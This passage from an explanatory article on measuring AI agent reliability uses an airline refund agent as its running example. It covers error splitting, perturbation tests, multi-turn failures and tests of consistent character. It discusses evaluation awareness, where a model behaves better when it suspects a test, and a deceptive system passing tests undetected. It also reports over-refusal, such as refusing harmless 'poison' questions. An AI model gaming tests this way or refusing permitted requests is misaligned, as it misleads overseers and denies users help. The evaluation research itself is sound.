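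A separate part of the study tested whether agents fail on long tasks because there is too much text to keep track of. For three of the four kinds of task, Mittal shortened the history the agent could see without changing the number of steps. Success then fell faster as tasks got longer than it did with the full history. Giving all the instructions in one message barely changed the rate of decline, though success was lower from the start. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text. But shortening the history also removed some of the agent's own earlier work, so the test shows that this way of saving space does harm and is weaker evidence about text length in general. Khanal and colleagues found that adding a notepad for the agent's observations didn't help either. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, six of the ten models did worse with it and none did clearly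 better.

Zhao cites *The illusion of diminishing returns* (2026), by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, among the experiments that study errors within a task directly, by scoring each step or by varying the length of the same task. For a full test, Zhao suggests running an agent repeatedly on a task and on shorter versions that stop partway through, and planting errors in some of the runs. An airline could have an agent rebook the first 2, 4, 8 and 16 passengers of the same tour group several times each, starting from the same bookings database, and record where the first mistake occurs. In some runs, the airline would put the first passenger on the wrong flight before the agent starts. If the agent then makes more mistakes with later passengers than in runs without the planted error, one error makes the next more likely. If the agent notices the wrong flight and corrects it, a long job is less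 risky than its number of steps alone would indicate.

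## Telling random failures from systematic ones

An airline that has run its agent many times on the same refund requests must decide what to do about the failed runs. If the agent always leaves out the cancellation fee on a certain type of fare, staff can find the mistake by reading two or three runs. A clearer instruction may remove it, but running the agent again won't help. If the agent instead refunds too much on one run, picks the wrong passenger on another and gets the third right, staff have no single fault to repair and can't predict the next mistake. However, if most runs still reach the correct refund, a majority vote across runs will usually find it.

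Most agents make both kinds of mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) adapts a standard statistical method to measure how much of each they make. The method divides error into a part that repeats and a part that varies from run to run.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct one, which means the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. For B, that is 1² + 1² = 2. Over many runs of the same question:

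error = the average squared distance between each answer and the correct answer

bias² = the squared distance between the average answer and the correct answer

variance = the average squared distance between each answer and the average answer

The error always equals bias² plus variance. The table compares a model that always answers B with one that is right half the time and otherwise splits its answers evenly between B and C.

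| | Always B | Half A, a quarter B, a quarter C |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| Error | 2 | 1.0 |
| Bias² | 2 | 0.375 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.625 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.625 |

For the second model, half the answers have an error of 2 and half have none, so the average error is 1.0. Bias² is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375, and the variance is the remaining 0.625. The variance also equals the probability that two runs give different answers, which is often the quickest way to calculate it.

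*Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every error repeats and approaches 1 if the errors are entirely random. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so questions with large errors count for more. Their main results use a version based on the logarithms of the probabilities instead of squares, but they report the same overall pattern with both.

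If a grader records only pass or fail, the ratio is the chance that an agent would pass a failed task on another run. It is 0 for the steady agent described earlier, which always fails the same two tasks, and 0.8 for the erratic one, which has an 80% chance of passing each task.

The published results of ShellBench are enough to calculate how often GPT-6 Astra succeeded on a second attempt after failing the first. Astra failed 37.5% of its attempts, and on 26.3% of tasks it succeeded in one or two of its three attempts. If two attempts at one of these mixed tasks are drawn at random, the first is a failure and the second a success one time in three, which amounts to 8.8% of pairs across all tasks. Dividing 8.8% by 37.5% shows that a second attempt succeeded after only about 23% of failures. Astra therefore failed again after most failures, although ShellBench's strict grading contributed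 to this.

### What Hägele and colleagues tested

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions on topics such as being switched off. They also repaired software in SWE-bench Verified, where the study measured error as the share of automated tests that the repaired program failed.

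Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put sample questions before the real one and ran each of ten sets three times. The variance on these tests therefore includes sensitivity to the sample questions as well as chance.

Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and the software repairs by how many actions it took. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions. In their blog post on the study, they call this their most robust finding. It adds to the evidence that success falls as tasks get longer by showing that the kind of failure changes too.

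The results for model size were less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 showed no rise in error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions.

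The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Each model followed its own predicted steps for 2,048 moves from thousands of starting points. As model size increased, the end points got closer to the lowest point on average, but their scatter shrank more slowly. The models always chose their most probable output, so the scatter came from the different starting points and not from repeated runs of one task.

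Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers reduced the variance to 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. For the second model in the table, averaging five answers would cut the variance from 0.625 to 0.125 and leave the bias² at 0.375. Taking the most common answer can remove the bias too, because with enough runs A will nearly always win the vote. Neither method would help the model that always answers B, and neither is practical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

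Hägele and colleagues suggest two reasons why errors become more scattered. First, a language model produces one step after another and must be trained to make those steps serve a single goal, which may get harder as the range of possible actions grows. Second, small deviations accumulate during a run unless something corrects them. The researchers say they tested neither explanation, but they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, as a possible sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA but rose with it on MMLU.

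### Long reasoning or hard questions

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain the main finding. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for the software runs. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was nearly the same in both halves.

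This comparison rules out the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model's answers vary more. The model may reason longer on some runs because it is undecided between two options. Some questions may also have wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible. For the software repairs, the study counted runs that hit their time or message limit as leaving the program unchanged, which could add variation among the longest runs.

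Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of cause and effect. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. It is unclear how the developers implement these budgets, but the result suggests that an unusually long run is more a symptom of scattered errors than their cause. Evaluators can still use length to decide which failed runs to repeat, but there is little reason to cut an agent's reasoning short to make the agent more consistent.

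### Why the ratio can rise as a model improves

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise a problem with the ratio itself. They made up several sets of answers to a three-option question and scored them with the code that Hägele and colleagues released. The table gives their results, together with the same ratio calculated from squared errors and the chance that two runs differ.

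| Answers in nine runs (A is correct) | Ratio, logarithmic version | Ratio, squared version | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A, 1 B | 1.000 | 0.89 | 20% |
| 1 A, 8 B | 0.125 | 0.11 | 20% |
| 4 A, 3 B, 2 C | 0.997 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 3 A, 3 B, 3 C | 0.940 | 0.50 | 67% |

The first two models are equally steady, but one gets nearly the highest possible error-incoherence and the other nearly the lowest. This is because a model that is usually right can only fail by departing from its usual answer, so its few errors count as scatter. The logarithmic version exaggerates this effect because its average puts almost all the weight on the most common answer, so the bias almost disappears if that answer is correct.

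The ratio can therefore rise just because a model has become more accurate. A question that a small model always gets wrong in the same way adds to its total error but not to its variance. Once a larger model can answer that question, the variance on other questions makes up more of the total error.

Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the original answers on the hardest fifth of MMLU with four other measures, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the same happened on GPQA. Larger models were more consistent on these questions, even where a larger share of their remaining errors was scattered. The Princeton group found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, but it tested agents on tasks with many steps.

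This objection seriously weakens the claim about model size, but it affects the finding about reasoning length less. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which would tend to lower the ratio, yet the ratio rose. Errors in the answer keys could still distort the comparison, since the study assumes there are none. Such errors cause correct answers to be marked wrong repeatedly, and on easy questions, where models make few real mistakes, these false failures could make up much of the measured bias.

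### What the study implies about future systems

Hägele and colleagues argue that if errors on long tasks are mostly scattered, the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes this and objects to the paper's use of "incoherent", which in ordinary English describes an agent that is confused or works against itself. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and an extremely capable system with tiny, scattered errors is highly incoherent.

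Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model and conceded that parts of the original blog post were sloppy. He explained that the measure describes only what errors consist of, not how many errors a model makes or how consistent its successful runs are. The team renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and revised the post, which now describes the measure's relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

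The new name removes much of the confusion, but the paper's abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings. The paper also includes a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by how well a single goal explains their behaviour, which is roughly the ordinary sense of coherence. Those rankings and the experiments measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

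The critic also points out that bias doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. In the optimiser experiment, small models got stuck because they could no longer follow the right path, and the measure counts that as bias. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may lack the knowledge. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he didn't understand the distinction between a lack of ability and a tendency to behave in a certain way. The objection stands, because the calculation can't separate ignorance from a wrong goal when both produce the same result.

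A system that deliberately deceived its users would be a more serious problem, and the critic thinks the paper rules this out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would appear as bias. This applies only to errors that a test detects. If the system behaved well whenever it was being tested, there would be no recorded error to divide into bias and variance.

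The two sides also disagree about how far small experiments can predict the behaviour of much more capable systems. The critic thinks the optimiser results provide almost no evidence about such systems. Sohl-Dickstein observes that trends in the total error of small models have often held for much larger ones, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. However, the trend in error-incoherence varies between experiments, and the other measures used by Graham and colleagues move in the opposite direction, so there is no stable trend to extend. Astra's results on ShellBench don't fit the prediction well either, since Astra is far more capable than the models in the study and most of its failures were repeated. The tasks and grading were different, though, so these results are a reason for caution but don't refute the prediction.

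### Using the split to choose a repair

The method is still useful for the smaller purpose of deciding how to fix an agent. Suppose an airline gives its agent three refund requests and runs each 30 times from the same starting state. Staff first sort the results by what the agent did, treating equally acceptable results as the same. Graham and colleagues warn that even a sound model's answers may vary when a question has two reasonable readings or the choice doesn't matter.

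| Results in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1: 3 correct, 27 leave out the cancellation fee | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Request 2: 18 correct, three different mistakes 4 times each | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Request 3: 15 correct, 15 refund the customer's other card | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Staff should read the runs with the most common wrong result before they rely on the ratios. For the first request, they would check that the answer key has the right fee, then look for the first step where the runs go wrong. The agent may never open the page with the fee, or may open it and misapply the rule. A better instruction or a program that calculates the fee could then fix nearly all the failures.

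Voting works well for the second request. If the runs are independent, choosing the most common of five proposed refunds raises the chance of getting the correct refund from 60% to about 81%.

The third request shows why the ratio isn't enough. Half the error is variance, but all 15 failures gave the same wrong result, which was as common as the correct one, so a vote between them is no better than tossing a coin. The most likely cause is an instruction that doesn't specify the card. If only pass or fail were recorded, the ratio would be 0.5 whether the failures were identical or all different.

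Scattered failures can also have several causes, which can't be told apart from a single number. An agent may lose track of an early instruction, or it may fail to look up a fact on some runs. Staff can test for the first by repeating the instruction just before the step that goes wrong, and for the second by supplying the missing fact. If neither change helps, the agent may be weighing two rules differently from run to run. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that describing such complicated behaviour in natural settings remains an open problem.

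Thirty runs are a reasonable start, but they give only a rough figure for a single request. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples gave stable estimates for the average over all questions, though not necessarily for each question. The difference between ratios of 0.10 and 0.73 is large enough to justify treating them differently, but the difference between 0.45 and 0.55 is not.

Some jobs have no answer key, so nobody can calculate the bias. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a partial substitute that works for probability estimates, because they have to agree with one another. For example, the chance that a flight leaves late must equal the average of its chances in good and bad weather, weighted by how likely each kind of weather is. The evaluator asks for the same estimates in three wordings and calculates the mismatch each time. If the mismatch scatters around zero, the wording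 is causing noise. If it stays away from zero in all three, the estimates have a persistent fault. An airline could apply the same idea to figures that must add up, such as each passenger's refund and the total for a group.

After a repair, staff should run the requests again and compare the amounts of error as well as error-incoherence. Before the repair, the total error across the three requests is 3.6 and error-incoherence is 0.35. If the airline fixes the fee problem completely, the total error halves to 1.8, but error-incoherence rises to 0.60. The agent has not become more erratic, because its behaviour on the other two requests is unchanged.

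## Changing the wording, the setting and the tools

An airline can rerun the same refund requests to check whether a repair has worked, but this won't show whether its agent can handle customers who phrase their requests differently, write in other languages or leave out details until asked. Testers check this with *perturbations*, which are deliberate changes to a task that should not affect the right behaviour. If the airline owes a customer $240, the agent should refund $240 whether she explains everything in one paragraph or in five short messages.

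### Why nobody can test every situation

Suppose the airline wants to vary six features of a refund request: the wording, the language, the format of the booking data, the state of the tools, the number of messages the details are spread across, and the amount of irrelevant text. If each feature has four values, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. Testing each combination five times would take 20,480 runs for a single request.

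People who test ordinary software have the same problem, and they often settle for covering every pair of values. Three features with two values each have eight combinations, but four cases are enough to cover every pair:

| Wording | Language | Booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | English | Working |
| Formal | Spanish | Failing |
| Casual | English | Failing |
| Casual | Spanish | Working |

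Any two columns of the table contain all four possible combinations of values. The airline's six features form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 240. Each case covers 15 of these combinations, so about two dozen well-chosen cases can cover them all.

This smaller set of cases can miss faults that occur only when three particular values combine. For example, no case in the table has a casual Spanish request arriving while the booking system is failing. Six features with four values each have 1,280 combinations of three values, and 24 cases can cover at most 480 of them. Agents also vary from run to run, which ordinary software mostly doesn't. If a pair of values makes the agent fail 20% of the time, one run of a case with that pair will miss the problem 80% of the time, and five runs will miss it 33% of the time.

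If a system fails a test case with six changes, the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. The tester has to undo them one at a time, and it helps to have measured the effect of each kind of change separately beforehand.

### Rewording and translating the request

A language model can easily produce paraphrases, but it may drop a detail or add one. Someone who has not seen the original can check a paraphrase by reading it and writing down the required result, such as the amount, the card and the passenger. If that result differs from the airline's list of required end states, the paraphrase has changed the task.

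This matters most when testers make the changes stronger. Raj and colleagues paraphrased 50 software repair tasks three, six and ten times in succession, and the agent's accuracy gradually declined. They treat the meaning as unchanged however many times a task is paraphrased, though they acknowledge that this is difficult to verify. Ten rounds of rewriting could easily lose a detail, so some of the decline may come from tasks that had become harder or impossible.

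Strong models usually lose little from a single rewording. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) rewrote 600 instructions as lists of short points and gave them to 15 models. On average, the models performed 95.1% as well as they did with the original instructions. Three of the smaller models fell to between 86% and 92% of their original performance, while several of the strongest lost almost nothing. These results are for single answers, but the Princeton group's agents varied more in how well they handled rewording.

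Testers sometimes translate an instruction into another language and back into English. This changes the phrasing, but the agent still reads English, so the test doesn't show how it would serve a customer who writes in Thai. To test that, the airline needs a Thai translation and a bilingual person to check it, especially the dates, since 03/04 is in March in some countries and in April in others. The airline should also check the grader on translated runs, because a model grader that reads Thai badly would make a reliable agent look unreliable.

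### Changing the data and breaking the tools

A tester can change the data by renaming fields, reordering columns or using another date format, but the answer key has to change to match. When Raj and colleagues renamed functions throughout a program, they applied the same renaming to the reference solution. Otherwise, a correct repair could have failed because it used the new names.

Their most extreme result came from a test of function calling, where the model has to write a correct command for a piece of software. When they required XML instead of JSON, two common ways of structuring data, the accuracy of OpenHands with Kimi-K2 fell to 0.001. The model produced XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, although it wrote the same commands correctly in JSON. This is a narrow weakness in one model, but a company using this agent would see it fail almost every time if a software update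 switched the format from JSON to XML.

Moving information can also reduce accuracy. The same agent's accuracy on software repairs dropped to 0.253, with a wide margin of ±0.165, when it had to fetch the fault description from a simulated issue tracker. Raj and colleagues consider this a more useful test than renaming variables because companies keep such descriptions in issue trackers.

To test how an agent handles tool faults, a tester intercepts its calls and returns an error, a timeout or garbled data for some of them. Suppose a refund takes ten calls and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing. Without retries, at least one call will fail in 89% of runs. If the agent retries each failed call once, the chance that some call fails every time is 34%, and with up to two retries it is about 8%. If the tool never recovers, the agent should tell the customer that it couldn't make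 the refund, so the tester needs a separate answer key for those runs.

An airline should also test what happens when a payment goes through but the agent gets a timeout instead of a confirmation, because a retry could pay the customer twice. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped well with tool faults. The researchers found no systematic link on GAIA between how hard a task was and how well agents withstood changes. They caution that their tests cover only some of the faults and format changes that agents meet in practice.

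### When instructions arrive in pieces

The largest effects come from giving a model its instructions gradually, as people often do when they start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban and Hayashi simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. For one school maths problem, the first message asked how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and separate later messages gave his rate of making snowballs, the number he wants and how fast they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the simulated user had no pieces left.

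The researchers ran each instruction ten times with each model. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The list version, which contained the same pieces in a single message, served as a control. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study.

| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several messages |
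|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Write commands for software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describe a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solve a maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarise documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The models tended to answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then to build on those answers after the user had supplied the facts. The researchers tested two models on instructions split into just two pieces, and both showed the problem. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their longer replies may have left more room for assumptions.

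Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the drop to unreliability rather than lost ability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. But four of the six tasks were marked right or wrong, and with the usual formula for percentiles, two correct answers in ten are enough for full aptitude on such a task. A model that went from ten correct answers to three would show no loss of aptitude. These figures therefore show that models could still sometimes succeed, but not that their ability was nearly intact.

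The simulated user also caused some of the variation, because it chose the order of the pieces and reworded them. When the researchers set the temperature to zero for both the user and the model, the gap between good and bad runs was still around 30 points.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the emphasis on unreliability. They argue that the model misreads what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this problem substantially reduced the drop in a range of models. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that guesses what the user wants will get different results depending on its guess. The good scores on the list version also support Liu and colleagues' view that the models could do the tasks.

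A simpler remedy is to repeat what the user has said. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it received the whole instruction at once and 59.1 when the instruction was split over several messages. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every new message raised the average to 65.3, and repeating them only once, in a final message, raised it to 76.6. An airline doesn't know which message will be a customer's last, but its agent could list the details of a refund and ask the customer to confirm them before it acts.

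The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current ones. The simulation was harder than most real conversations because the user revealed so little at a time, although it helped that the user always supplied everything needed in the end.

### Adding irrelevant text

Real requests and files contain a lot of irrelevant material, so a tester can add a paragraph about the customer's holiday, an old email thread or bookings for other people. The added text must not change the correct result under the airline's policy. Even a seemingly irrelevant sentence about a funeral would change it if the airline gives special refunds after a death in the family.

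Some of the additions by Raj and colleagues are open to this objection. In the software repairs, they sometimes added a time limit or a reminder to follow standard coding practice, and an agent could reasonably work differently in response. Another of their tests avoids the problem by adding unused code to program files, except those the correct repair would change. The agent did not get steadily worse as the amount of unused code increased, and it did better with a medium amount than with a small one, so it was apparently able to ignore the added code.

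### The robustness ratio and the noise floor

The usual score for these tests is the *robustness ratio* from the Princeton study, the success rate with a change divided by the success rate without it. Gains and losses on different tasks cancel out in this ratio. An agent might handle 80 of 100 refund requests correctly both before and after rewording, with 15 new failures and 15 new successes. The ratio would be 1, although the result changed for 30 customers. The Princeton group also caps the ratio at 1, which biases it slightly downward. If rewording has no real effect, an agent that handled 80 of the original requests correctly might by chance handle 76 in one reworded test and 84 in another. The uncapped ratios, 0.95 and 1.05, average 1, but with the cap they average 0.975.

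Counting the requests whose result changed avoids the problem of cancellation, but some results would have changed even with identical wording. The tester has to measure this *noise floor* by repeating the original requests. If two runs with identical wording disagree on 10% of requests, and runs with the original and paraphrased wording disagree on 15%, only 5 percentage points are due to the change in wording.

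A model's answers can vary a lot even when the wording stays the same. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that ran identical legal questions 1,000 times on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On complex tasks, consistency was 97% to 100% for multiple-choice questions, 17% to 61% for legal analysis, and below 26% for legal research. Someone who rewords a legal research question once and gets a different answer therefore learns almost nothing about the effect of the wording.

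Simple subtraction can still go wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time with the original wording and 90% with a clearer version. Two runs of the original disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run of the original and a run of the clearer version. Subtraction gives an effect of zero, although the new wording has helped a great deal. The remedy is to repeat both versions and subtract the average of their noise:

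effect = D(original, new) − ½ × [D(original, original) + D(new, new)]

D is the share of pairs of runs that end differently. Two runs of the clearer version disagree 18% of the time, so the effect is 0.50 − ½ × (0.50 + 0.18), or 0.16. When a run can only pass or fail, the effect always equals the squared difference between the two success rates, here 0.4². Squares can't be negative, so an improvement on one task can't cancel out a decline on another. A tester can average the effect over all tasks and take the square root to get a difference in success rates.

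Raj and colleagues apply the same comparison, apart from a factor of two, to the sequence of actions an agent takes. They replace D with a measure of how much two sequences differ and run each version at least twice. They then average the effect over the tasks and divide it by its standard error to test whether it is larger than chance would explain.

Their test for end results is much less useful. It compares the agent's agreement across all versions with perfect agreement, so a significant result shows only that the agent is sometimes inconsistent, which one pair of runs with different results would show without any statistics. The formula would divide zero by zero for a perfectly consistent agent. The significant results Raj and colleagues report for end results are therefore not evidence that the wording mattered. An airline can avoid this problem by applying their method for sequences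 to its pass-or-fail results.

### Whether people would do any better

People are inconsistent too, so an airline choosing between an agent and its own staff needs to compare the two. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary for businesses, reports that models vary far less than people when they repeat a decision, but often react more strongly to small changes in the situation.

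The paper behind the summary supports only part of this. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude models act as sellers in 60 rounds of an auction, setting a price from 0 to 100 in each round below which the item would not be sold. They compared 40 copies of each model with 40 people. The standard deviation of people's prices was 23.2, two to three times that of the models' prices. This figure combines differences between people with changes in each person's prices between rounds, so it doesn't show how often one person would repeat a decision.

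The evidence on small changes is weaker. When the researchers told GPT-4o to seek risk, its average price rose from 16 to 82 and it sold the item in 8% of rounds instead of 94%. But an instruction to take risks is not a small change, and the people in the comparison did not receive it. People reacted more than the models when the number of bidders changed. They kept raising their prices as bidders were added, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices stayed between 20 and 26 with four or more. Economists regard raising the price in response to more bidders as a mistake, so the models' steadiness was a strength here.

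*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) provides better evidence that models overreact. It tested models on a game designed for people, in which players choose one of several baskets of hidden prizes and can pay to reveal what is inside. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, gives figures for the 14 models in the study. People accepted a preselected basket about 88% of the time, while several models did so 99% to 100% of the time. When the game highlighted unhelpful information, people used it 57% of the time and most models used it 83% to 100% of the time. However, some models followed a late suggestion less often than people did. Recent reasoning models sometimes came closer to human behaviour, but used much more computation. The game is artificial, but a preselected option on a booking page is a similar cue.

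Models can also react too little to changes. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) gave four leading models a rule, then changed the situation so that the rule no longer suited it. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 stuck to the rule almost completely, while Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. An agent that rigid could score perfectly on every perturbation described so far, because none of them should change its behaviour. The airline therefore also needs to test pairs of requests that look alike but require different results, such as one where the customer cancelled the flight and one where the airline did.

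### Why a test may not resemble the job

Even well-designed perturbations usually start from a task with complete instructions, while real requests often leave out details. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, with renamed fields, reordered data and tool faults at realistic rates. This would also make it harder for agents to find the answers online.

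A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A database with only six passengers or a customer called Test User could reveal that a run is a test. Suppose an agent recognises 60% of test runs as tests and breaks a rule in 1% of those, but breaks it in 5% of the runs it believes are real. The measured rate will be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%, about half the 5% the airline would see in use.

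Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it. They can also show the model a mixture of real and test records and ask which are which. This measures whether it can tell them apart when asked, but it may not make that distinction during ordinary work. Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. To measure that, evaluators have to run the same task with and without the clues that it is a test, then compare the difference in results with the noise floor, as they would for a paraphrase.

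The most direct remedy is to build tests from real work, as ShellBench did. An airline can go further and replay last month's refund requests on a copy of its bookings database, after replacing personal details without giving every customer the same invented name. But if the agent asks a question that the original employee didn't ask, the old record contains no answer, and the tester has to use a simulated customer.

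## Checking whether values and character hold across conversations

An airline's AI agent may refund the right amount however customers phrase their requests, but still apply different standards to different customers. For example, it might admit the airline's mistake to a customer who threatens to sue and hide it from one who doesn't. Some developers publish a *specification*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Testers have to compare many different conversations to find out whether a model follows its specification.

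### The same standards in different answers

A model has a *consistent character*, in a testable sense, if it applies the same standards of honesty, caution and respect for instructions across users, topics, roles and conversation lengths. Its answers may still differ. A passenger whose mother has just died and a travel agent with 40 bookings need different messages about a cancelled flight, but the model should tell both the truth about their refunds.

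*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked for help building self-defence tools. All the OpenAI models tested refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The graders judged that all these answers complied with OpenAI's specification, although a frightened user would find some far more helpful.

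Identical answers don't prove that a model applies a standard. A model that refuses every question containing the word "poison" is consistent, but it also refuses to tell a parent which houseplants could poison a toddler.

### Finding a rule that is clear enough to test

The tester starts with one statement from the specification and works out what it requires in particular cases. This can be difficult because the rules sometimes conflict. Zhang and colleagues used models to write more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user who is about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

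Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a model grader scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers then checked samples of answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five failed this check, or left the graders unsure, on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly. In some of these cases, rules in the specification conflicted. For example, if a request could serve either research or harm, refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions", but answering may break a safety rule.

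The three model graders, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also applied the rules differently. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers and o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. One answer gave a parent a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, but Claude flagged it for the omissions.

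The study shows why a tester should decide what a rule requires in each case before running the test. Otherwise, two different results may both come from permissible readings of the same rule. The study compared models with one another, though, so it doesn't show whether any one model is consistent.

### Matched pairs

Next, the tester writes pairs of requests that differ only in something irrelevant to the rule. Suppose the rule is to assume that users have good intentions. Version A of each request contains small errors typical of someone who learned English as an adult, and version B asks for the same thing in fluent English. One pair might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and another might ask how to open a locked car without the key.

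A tester can easily introduce a relevant difference between two versions without noticing. Zhang and colleagues criticise OpenAI's models for refusing to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though the specification requires models to write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. But only the essay would have to argue for a false claim about health. As with paraphrases, the tester can catch such differences by having someone else write down what the rule requires in each version, then dropping any pair where the answers differ.

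The set should include requests the model ought to answer as well as ones it ought to refuse. A model that refuses everything treats both versions of a request alike, so only the requests it should have answered will show that it refuses too much.

The tester runs each version in a new conversation. Suppose 200 pairs give these results:

| | Refuses version B | Answers version B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses version A | 30 | 24 |
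| Answers version A | 8 | 138 |

In 168 pairs, the model treats both versions alike. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 32. If the quality of the English made no difference, the model would be equally likely to refuse only A or only B, so the tester would expect about 16 pairs of each kind. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0

Chance produces a value of 8.0 or more in about 0.5% of tests, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. The usual threshold is 3.84, which chance exceeds 5% of the time. The formula is less accurate when few pairs have different results, so the tester should then calculate the probability directly by treating each of those pairs as a fair coin toss. Here, the probability that 32 tosses split 24 to 8 or more unevenly is 0.7%.

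Pairing makes the test more sensitive. The model refuses 27% of the A versions and 19% of the B versions. If these rates had come from two unrelated sets of 200 requests, the standard test for comparing two rates would have given a value of only 3.6, because one set might have contained riskier requests. But the pairs must be independent. Two hundred copies of one request, each naming a different cleaning product, provide much less evidence than 200 different requests.

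McNemar's test shows that the model is stricter with version A, but not which version it handles correctly. Someone has to read the 32 pairs to find out whether the model turns away harmless users with imperfect English or helps fluent users it should refuse. Like the robustness ratio, the test misses changes that cancel out, so the tester should also compare the number of changed results with the noise floor.

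### What a model says it would do

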